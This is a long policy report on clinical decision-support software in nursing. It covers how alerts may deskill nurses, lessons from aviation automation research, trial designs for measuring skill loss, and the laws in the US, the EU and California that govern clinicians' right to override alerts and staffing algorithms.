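A nurse who handles alerts well may no longer be able to recognise a deteriorating patient without them. To preserve this skill, a hospital has to give nurses regular practice without alerts and tell them afterwards whether they were right. It also has to test them, because clinicians may not notice their own decline. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes deskilling as simple to treat in principle, by restoring the practice that software displaced, and easy to detect through performance assessments. But hospitals do not routinely assess whether nurses can recognise deterioration without alerts.

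Yuichi Mori, a co-author of the Polish colonoscopy study, told Scientific American in June 2026 that there was "no established solution against deskilling right now". The 2026 Norwegian trial he co-wrote tested what happened after clinics removed the software, so it does not offer a solution for hospitals with useful alerts, which will want to keep them. Aviation has worked on the problem for longer, and Margondai and colleagues call it the best-established template for what automation does to skill.

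### Which flying skills faded

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying. Eleven at least sometimes practised with the autopilot off, but none practised navigating without the flight computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and works out the next step of the route.

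| Task | Errors |
|---|---|
| Holding the course by hand on arrival | 1 of 48 |
| Holding the altitude by hand on arrival | 5 of 48 |
| Holding the speed by hand on arrival | 7 of 48 |
| Setting the final approach course without the flight computer | 4 of 16 |
| Identifying the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Flying the published heading after that point | 6 of 16 |
| Keeping to the assigned altitude with a faulty altimeter | 12 of 16 |

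The pilots could still steer, but they often lost track of where they were or what came next. Only one completed the navigation exercise without an error. The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of faulty instruments. All 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong with the altimeter, but five did not compare it with the working one on the other side of the cockpit. When the airspeed readings failed, half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times before resolving the problem.

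About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time when the flight computer was navigating and 5% when it was not. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who keep following the flight while the computer navigates may retain the skill. However, some pilots may simply be less attentive, with or without a computer.

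The study did not test the same pilots before they began using automation, so it can't prove that they got worse. The researchers infer the decline partly from a 1971 experiment in which pilots trained to proficiency and then stopped flying for four months. Their hand-eye skills held up, but their memory for procedures and their awareness of the aircraft's position deteriorated. Hand-eye skills also need some practice. *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared 57 pilots with high and low levels of practice and training and found that these levels had a significant effect on how they flew.

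If the same division holds in nursing, nurses would still know how to take a blood pressure long after they had become slower to notice that a patient's signs don't fit together.

### What regulators advise, and how a ward differs

The US Federal Aviation Administration encourages airlines to let pilots fly by hand. Its *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) recommends that pilots do so when conditions permit, and that they fly an entire departure and arrival by hand at least periodically. The captain should first consider the weather, traffic, time of day and the crew's experience. The document advises against quotas for manual flying, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them.

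The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), which is also non-binding, adds that airlines should regularly evaluate pilots' manual flying and include scenarios the pilots do not expect. Pilots know the standard exercises so well that their performance on them may not show how skilled they are.

The regulators want to keep automation. ICAO's *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), a regional safety advisory from the UN's aviation agency, credits new cockpit technology with reducing fatal accidents. It also reports that pilots at three large airlines flew by hand for less than five minutes per flight on average, so they get little practice even with official encouragement.

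Hospitals can't simply copy the advice that pilots practise flying without the autopilot. A pilot who drifts off altitude can see the error on the instruments and turn the autopilot back on, and a second pilot is watching. A nurse who misses a patient's subtle decline often has no instrument showing the mistake and no colleague watching, so turning off the alerts gives nurses practice but little feedback. Nurses are also harder to grade precisely, because a flight instructor knows the assigned altitude, while experts may disagree about whether a patient was deteriorating.

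The comparison also exaggerates how much nurses have handed over, since an autopilot does all the steering.

### Sessions with the AI off

Writing on behalf of the European Society for Organ Transplantation, Kourounis, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) recommend periodic "AI-off" practice in *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*. The work they cite for this describes a curriculum for teaching ultrasound to kidney specialists and does not test whether such sessions preserve skill. *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* also proposes "AI-free" time without testing it. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, a survey of specialists in lung procedures from ten countries, found broad support for countermeasures but collected only opinions.

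The Polish clinics in effect already had AI-off sessions, because their doctors still did 47% of the counted colonoscopies without the software after it arrived. Even so, their unaided detection rate was lower than before. If that was a real loss of skill, unaided practice alone did not prevent it. Missing feedback could be one reason, because a doctor who overlooks an adenoma with the software off will usually not find out. But the Japanese doctors also alternated between working with and without the software, and their unaided rates did not fall.

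A hospital could hide the scores from the bedside nurse for a shift while the software kept running. The nurse would write down which patients worried her. Afterwards, an experienced colleague could review the patients she and the software had disagreed about, judging by what had happened to them since rather than by the score alone, which is so often wrong.

### Simulated patients and outage drills

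Real wards provide few cases to practise on, but a nurse could work through several in an afternoon of simulation. Casner and colleagues cite good evidence that computer-based simulators can help pilots maintain cognitive skills. In the eye-tracking study, researchers staged realistic medical decisions in a simulated intensive care room, but they did not test whether practice preserves a skill.

Pilots who said their airline's training included puzzling instrument readings did no better with the faulty instruments than other pilots. Casner and colleagues suspect that these pilots had rehearsed only a few familiar failures. A nursing exercise should therefore vary the cause of the decline. It should also include patients who are fine, because a nurse who knows that every simulated patient will collapse isn't being tested on whether she notices. She should have something to observe besides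 vital signs, and an actor can provide this better than a mannequin.

An outage drill tests the whole ward, including whether staff know whom to call and where the paper charts are. An announced drill doesn't test how staff handle silent failures, in which the software still seems to be working. Casner and colleagues ran something close to an unannounced drill when they disabled the pilots' warning system. A hospital could run a similar test with a simulated patient who looks ill but has a reassuringly low score, and see whether the nurse trusts the score.

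### Delaying access for trainees

Kourounis and colleagues warn that clinicians may never acquire core skills if they rely on AI too early. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound operators, recommends that training preserve unaided scanning, although it acknowledges that there is no direct evidence of deskilling in that profession.

Most of the relevant experiments come from outside medicine. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), some participants had an AI assistant for the first 12 problems but not for the last three. On those three, they solved fewer and skipped more than people who had never had the assistant. In the first experiment, more people dropped out of the comparison group than the AI group, which may have exaggerated the gap. The researchers addressed this in a second experiment.

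*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study of high-school mathematics in which unrestricted AI improved students' practice scores but lowered their scores once it was removed. A tutoring version that guided their work avoided most of the harm. This suggests that a hospital might not need to withhold alerts from trainees for months if it made them commit to a judgement before seeing each alert. But trainee nurses, unlike the maths students, must also learn to notice that there is a problem to solve, and these experiments were too brief to establish a lasting loss of skill.

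### Detecting a change in the clinician

Good results with the software on do not show that clinicians have kept their skill. In a study of logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people's performance with AI overestimated how well they did alone afterwards. Comparing the same clinicians with and without the software is not enough either. Suppose a hospital tests its nurses a year after introducing alerts:

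| Nurses' history | Software during the test | Deteriorating patients noticed, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Never used it | Off | 70 |
| Using it for the first time | On | 80 |
| Used it all year | On | 75 |
| Used it all year | Off | 60 |

If the hospital tested only the nurses who had used the alerts all year, it would find that they notice 15 more patients with alerts than without. But with alerts, they notice only 5 more than nurses who had never had them. The other 10 appear because the nurses who used alerts have become worse at noticing patients without the software, which makes the software look better.

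Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, give each of these differences a name:

- The immediate effect compares first-time users with people who have never had the software (80 − 70 = +10).
- The habituation effect compares long-term users with first-time users, all with the software on (75 − 80 = −5).
- The global effect is the sum of those two, and compares long-term users with people who have never had the software (75 − 70 = +5).
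- The skilling effect compares people who have just lost the software with people who never had it (60 − 70 = −10). A negative value indicates deskilling.

A before-and-after study of the same nurses comes closer to measuring the skilling effect, but anything else that changed during the year could also explain the result. A review of 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them medical, found that only 51 dealt with how behaviour changes over repeated use.

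Many trials randomize each decision, so each clinician sees the software's advice for only some patients. All the clinicians then become partly accustomed to the advice, so no group remains unexposed. Wang and Baiocchi calculate the resulting error for a simple model of growing automation bias. If the software is right 80% of the time, shows its advice for half the decisions, and long exposure makes clinicians 20 percentage points more likely to agree with it, a long trial would understate the global effect by 0.5 × (2 × 0.8 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.06, or 6 percentage points.

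One proposed design, the "stepped double wedge" trial, randomizes clinicians instead of decisions. Some clinicians always have the software, some never have it, some start without it and receive it at staggered times, and the rest start with it and lose it at staggered times. Each time a group loses the software, researchers can compare its decisions with those of clinicians who have not yet had it. Both groups work without the software in the same month, so a change in season or workload should affect them equally.

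The design needs many participants. In one simulation with moderately growing automation bias, it needed more than about 830 clinicians to estimate the global effect more accurately than a simpler design that randomizes each decision. However, it can measure the skilling effect, which the simpler design cannot do without further assumptions. Wang and Baiocchi tested the design with mathematics and simulations, not on clinicians.

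### A study for wards

Nurses on a ward talk to each other and share patients, so a hospital system would have to randomize whole wards. With 40 wards, ten could have alerts throughout and ten could go without them until the end. Another ten could get alerts in two groups, one after six months and the other after 12, and the last ten could start with alerts and lose them on the same schedule. The CONCERN trial covered 74 units, so a trial of this size is feasible if few nurses move between wards.

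Nurses would score their worry about each patient before seeing any alert. Where alerts were turned off, the software would keep running without showing them to nurses. Reviewers who did not know the scores would examine every patient who collapsed or went to intensive care, and a random sample of the rest. The sample is needed to check for false alarms, because a nurse who worried about every patient would not miss any who deteriorated.

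Detecting a fall from 70% to 60% would take about 350 deteriorations in each group, even before allowing for differences between wards. At the Mayo Clinic's rate of one confirmed case per 82 patient-shifts, it would take more than three months to record that many across five full wards of 28 patients with two shifts a day, and a short dip in skill could be over by then. The nurses should therefore also judge a set of simulated patients within a week of losing the alerts, and again two months later. A quick recovery would suggest that they had lost a habit rather than a skill.

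Scoring every patient gives nurses practice, which could protect them from the decline the study is meant to detect. Some wards should therefore record scores only during short test periods.

### Withholding a helpful tool

Clinicians who practise on real patients without the software may deprive those patients of help. Kaiser's results imply that its system avoids one death for every 26 patients flagged, and it flags about one patient a day on a ward of 35. By that estimate, a ward that went without the system for 26 days would have one additional death. Turning it off for one 12-hour shift a month would lead to about one additional death every four years. The study was not fully randomized, but a hospital that accepts its estimate can't treat shifts without the system as harmless.

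Patients lose less from unaided practice where the software adds little. In a German randomized trial reported in heise online's *Colonoscopy study*, ten very experienced doctors found adenomas in 34.5% of patients with AI and 32.9% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Robert Hüneburg, who led a trial in patients with a hereditary cancer risk, says in AGA's *AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds* that the benefit may be modest when examinations are already good. Less experienced clinicians often gain more from the software, so their patients may lose most from unaided practice, even though these clinicians need it most.

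AI-off practice on a working ward is hard to justify when simulation could provide the same practice, because current patients would carry a risk for the benefit of others. Supporters can reply that future patients will need nurses who can manage during an outage or catch what the software misses. Airline passengers accept a similar risk when a pilot flies by hand, but the FAA asks pilots to choose suitable conditions.

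When practice needs real patients, a hospital can hide the alerts from the bedside nurse and keep sending them to a remote nurse, as Kaiser does. If the remote nurse confirmed a concern before the bedside nurse raised one, the rapid response nurse would go to the patient as usual. The bedside nurse might try less hard if she knew someone else was watching the patient, but the alert would still protect the patient.

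## Who may override an alert or a staffing number

A nurse who can still recognise a wrong alert must also be free to act on that judgement. Hospitals generally say that nurses have this freedom, but in Henderson, Adam Hart could do so only by defying the charge nurse. HCA and some of its nurses also disagree about whether local managers can change a schedule.

### Why nurses may not use the right

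In August 2026, the commercial firm Black Book Research surveyed 202 nurses about AI at work. TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* reports that only 38% felt safe overriding the AI.

| What nurses reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Managers can trace individual activities to a nurse | 71% |
| They spend more time explaining decisions to managers and other staff | 58% |
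| They write extra documentation to explain exceptions | 57% |
| Managers treat AI output as objective even when it lacks context | 56% |
| They changed the timing of charting or the sequence of care to avoid negative flags | 52% |
| Their employer uses AI-derived data for performance reviews or coaching | 51% |
| They use workarounds to reduce alerts | 49% |
| They are less willing to report a near miss | 33% |

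The sample is so small that the 38% would have a margin of error of about 7 points even if Black Book had chosen the nurses at random. The firm also earns its money from research on health technology, so it benefits financially from striking results. The questions covered AI of every kind, including software that drafts notes, and some of the other 62% may have been unsure. The survey therefore gives a rough idea of the barriers but can't show how often nurses follow a sepsis alert they believe to be wrong.

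The extra documentation matters because most alerts are false. If 88 of 100 sepsis alerts are false and each override takes two minutes to explain, a nurse who correctly overrides all 88 spends nearly three hours writing explanations. Acting on a false alert also takes time, but the protocol already justifies the action.

An override also leaves a record of the nurse's name and the time, which a manager can find within minutes if the patient later collapses. If the nurse was right to withhold fluids, the patient's lungs stay clear and nobody has a reason to look at the record. Managers who judge overrides only after something has gone wrong will therefore see mostly the bad ones.

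Some of the nurses' responses could make the software worse. A system such as CONCERN uses the time of an entry as a sign that the nurse is worried, so nurses who chart at different times to avoid a flag give it misleading data. A hospital also needs reports of near misses to find out which alerts are unsafe.

### Liability for following or rejecting the software

A clinician can get into legal trouble for following an alert or for overriding it. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), California judges doctors by the standard of care, which is the skill and care that reasonably careful doctors would use in the same circumstances. Following an alert does not automatically meet that standard. If a nurse gives fluids to a dialysis patient because of a sepsis flag, a lawyer can argue that a careful nurse would have noticed the dialysis catheter. If she rejects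 a correct flag, the lawyer can show that she received a warning.

Hospitals often leave unresolved who may override an alert or a staffing number. Wells and Park found that nurses frequently had to work with new tools without guidance on who was responsible for the tools' errors. In a separate survey of 118 nurse managers, reported in Black Book Research's *Nurses Week Report* (2026), respondents were open to AI that helps with charting, but only if it did not shift legal or audit risk to bedside staff.

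The hospital or the software company can try to shift liability to the clinician by arguing in court that the failure to override a wrong output was a "superseding cause", an event that breaks the causal link between the software and the harm. California bars defendants from claiming that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but they can still blame the clinician who did not override it. A right to override can therefore become a reason to hold the clinician responsible.

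### What the FDA's guidance covers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which clinical software it regulates as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the current guidance, is non-binding but explains how the agency reads a 2016 law. Under that law, software is exempt only if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals such as a continuous sensor reading.
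- It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines.
- It supports a professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment without replacing or directing their judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

A continuous sensor like the BioButton fails the first condition, but vital signs that a nurse takes every few hours generally do not count as a signal pattern. The FDA also considers how soon the predicted event would happen. It does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that estimates a patient's general risk of future cardiovascular events from a few known factors. If the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it remains a focus of the agency's oversight. Kaiser's system predicts deterioration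 within 12 hours, so it looks more like the second case.

Lawyers' accounts of how the guidance treats automation bias seem to conflict. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* says the FDA removed automation bias and time pressure from its discussion of whether software merely supports a decision. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* says the agency still warns that clinicians may rely on software too much, especially when time is short. Both can be correct if the warning now falls under the fourth condition, independent review, which Faegre Drinker (2026) also links to automation bias.

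That condition concerns what the software is intended to do. A company can list the factors behind each score, but a nurse with six patients may not have time to read them. Experiments also found that explanations did little to protect clinicians from wrong advice. The guidance determines what the FDA oversees and does not give nurses a right to override anything. Software that only forecasts how many nurses a ward needs probably falls outside the guidance, because it does not diagnose or treat patients.

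### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely on the system too much), and disregard, override or reverse its output. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

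The Act therefore connects the power to override with the ability to use it well. But it imposes duties on companies and hospitals. It does not give every nurse who receives an alert the right to reject it, so a hospital might assign oversight to a supervisor who never sees the patient.

The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including some in employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The later date will probably apply to most deterioration alerts.

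A staffing algorithm falls under the employment category if it makes decisions affecting the terms of employment, evaluates workers' performance, or allocates tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits. This clearly includes software that gives a nurse fewer shifts because of how fast she works, but not software that estimates a ward's total workload from patients' ages and diagnoses. A scheduling program that matches nurses to shifts by skill and preference is harder to classify because the Act does not specify whether a professional qualification counts as a personal trait. A hospital could therefore have to meet these duties for the program that chooses which nurses work on a ward, but not for the one that determines how many are needed.

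### California's two bills

California nearly gave clinicians explicit protection for overriding software. In August 2026, its legislature passed two bills sponsored by the California Nurses Association, part of National Nurses United. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1979 and vetoed AB 2575 on 30 September.

California's AB 1979, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires hospitals and clinics to take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed professionals can still exercise independent judgement when decision-support software informs a patient's care. It also prohibits them from letting AI independently perform clinical tasks that are legally reserved for licensed professionals. According to Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026), the law covers AI whose output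 aids decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. This description fits a deterioration alert but probably not a staffing number, because a staffing number concerns a whole ward.

An earlier draft of AB 1979 was stricter and would have required hospitals to ensure that professionals actually exercised independent judgement. In *AB 1979 (Bonta)*, Farouk (2026) objected on behalf of the California Hospital Association that only the individual clinician can do that, and that the draft's definitions covered almost everything clinicians do with AI, including predictive deterioration scores. The association became neutral after lawmakers narrowed the wording (California Hospital Association, *AB 1979 (Bonta, D-Alameda)*).

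Farouk had a point, since no hospital can make a nurse think for herself. But the final wording is easier to satisfy. A hospital might argue that a button for dismissing an alert preserves her ability to disagree, even if she never has time to examine the patient first. *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策* (World Journal, in Chinese) says it is unclear whether the law bans anything hospitals do now. Spokespeople for the bill's author and the nurses' association gave no examples.

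AB 2575 dealt more directly with the fear of blame. The June version of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026) barred employers from retaliating against workers "solely" for overriding or relying on decision-support software. Workers could have complained to the state's Labor Commissioner. The bill also barred hospitals and software companies from using the superseding-cause defence. CalMatters' *AB 2575* (2026) shows that the final version kept both protections.

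A committee of the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), which licenses therapists and social workers, heard in April that the bill might shield employees from any professional accountability. Lawmakers then added the word "solely" and a statement that workers must still meet the standard of care. In his veto, Newsom called the "solely" standard impractical and said the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge clinical care.

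His first objection is sound, because an employer who wants to punish a nurse for an override can usually find a second reason, such as late charting, and the protection would then no longer apply. Removing the word would strengthen the ban but bring back the worry about accountability. The California Hospital Association says in *AB 2575 (Ortega, D-Hayward)* that the bill would have prevented hospitals from acting against a worker "even when a patient is harmed". That overstates the June text, under which a hospital could still have disciplined a nurse whose care fell below the standard.

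The liability clause was also narrower than it sounds. Defendants could still have presented evidence that others shared the fault. A nurse's failure to override would no longer have freed the hospital from liability, but the nurse could still have been partly responsible.

A third California law, SB 947, may indirectly reduce the fear of overriding. From 1 July 2027, it will prohibit employers from disciplining or dismissing a worker based on software output alone. A manager will have to support the decision with other evidence, such as a supervisor's review. This could help a nurse with a high override rate, but only if the manager looks at the patients involved in those overrides.

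### Proposals and laws elsewhere in the United States

A Texas law in force since September 2025 requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis or treatment to personally review its recommendations before making a clinical decision, according to the law firm Akerman. This discourages blind acceptance, but it also makes it easier to blame practitioners for missing an error, and the law does not provide time for the review.

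The *Right to Override Act*, proposed in the U.S. Senate, would protect clinicians who use their own judgement to override decision-support software. According to Congress.wiki, it would prohibit employers from punishing clinicians for overriding a recommendation or reporting a safety concern, but would bring substantial compliance and litigation costs. In Illinois, *HB4804* (2026) would keep AI decision support under the control of a registered nurse. The bill went to the Rules Committee in February 2026.

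Few such proposals become law. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) counts more than 280 state bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, of which governors had signed 29. Some of these measures have little to do with overriding alerts or staffing numbers. The Washington Nurse's *Sorry AI, you can’t call yourself a nurse* (2026) reports, for example, that Washington legislators voted to reserve titles such as "registered nurse" for licensed humans.

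### What nurses' organisations and employers want

Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*, describes National Nurses United as unusually outspoken about AI among American unions. The union does not reject AI entirely, but it argues that the software produces false alarms and misses things nurses would notice. In the union's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, Sandy Reding, president of the California Nurses Association, calls nurses "the last line of defense" for patients and says employers want machines to overrule them.

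The American Nurses Association puts more emphasis on involving nurses in the choice and design of tools. Wells, McIntyre and Boston-Leary, in *The pursuit of equity in nurse staffing and AI*, report that the association's expert group called for clear, nurse-led guardrails. They also cite a survey of more than 1,000 nurses in which 39% named staffing or scheduling as an area where AI could help. Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the association's parent organisation, is enthusiastic about sepsis models that could detect a pulse climbing from 87 to 125 over six hours. But he told Hagland (2026), in *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*, that he worries nurses are not governing the tools they receive. In another survey, *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust*, only 19% believed that nurses had a real say in choosing and introducing AI.

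Hospital employers publicly agree that clinicians should have the final say, but they oppose rules that might make ordinary software unlawful or limit their power to discipline unsafe care. Epic opposed AB 1979, and Kaiser opposed it unless lawmakers amended it. KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026) reports that nurses picketed Kaiser hospitals over AI in the week after the bill passed.

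Nurses can also seek union contracts that let them challenge discipline through a grievance procedure. A contract could address Newsom's second objection by sending disputes to a panel that includes nurses. AI was one of the concerns when 15,000 New York nurses went on strike in January 2026, and the dispute continued after they returned to work in February. In July, Montefiore Hospitals in the Bronx laid off 12 nurses who reviewed whether patients needed care and whether insurance covered it. A contract clause that protected only bedside overrides would not have saved their jobs. Truthdig's *New York City Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Them* (2026) reports that the nurses blamed a tool they had started using after the strike, but Montefiore denied replacing them with it.

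In Massachusetts, the nurses' union has raised concerns about skill loss during a contract dispute with the state's largest hospital network. The union's executive director, Joe-Ann Fergus, says newer clinicians who use AI early are at greater risk, and that this is already visible in triage. She gave no figures, but the concern matters for contracts as well as training, because nurses who have lost the skill will benefit little from a right to override.

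### What an override right can achieve

A nurse can reject a wrong alert only if she recognises that it is wrong and is willing to say so. The table uses hypothetical figures for 100 wrong alerts.

| Situation | Recognised as wrong | Share of those she overrides | Overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nurse, afraid of blame | 60 | Half | 30 |
| Skilled nurse, fully protected | 60 | All | 60 |
| Nurse who has lost skill, fully protected | 40 | All | 40 |
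| Nurse who has lost skill, afraid of blame | 40 | Half | 20 |

In this example, legal protection doubles the number of wrong alerts she overrides, which is a good reason to provide it. But even under a perfect law, she would fail to override 40 of the 100 wrong alerts, or 60 if her skill had declined. Mia Bonta, who wrote AB 1979, acknowledged the problem when she said that keeping a human in the loop is "not a panacea". She cited the experiment with deliberately biased models, in which clinicians were free to reject the model's advice.

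The right to override an alert also lets clinicians reject correct alerts, and experiments suggest they often do. Hospitals therefore have a legitimate reason to review overrides. To avoid frightening nurses, they could also review a random sample of accepted alerts and keep both reviews separate from performance ratings.

An override right does nothing for a patient whom the software never flags, because there is no alert to override.

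Staffing numbers are even harder to override, because a charge nurse who rejects one also needs authority to call in another nurse or stop admissions. A legal limit on patients per nurse helps because it applies even if nobody objects, but it does not fully account for how sick the patients are. California's limit of five patients per nurse on medical and surgical wards would have allowed the shortage on the hypothetical ward with the rating error, because no nurse there had more than five.
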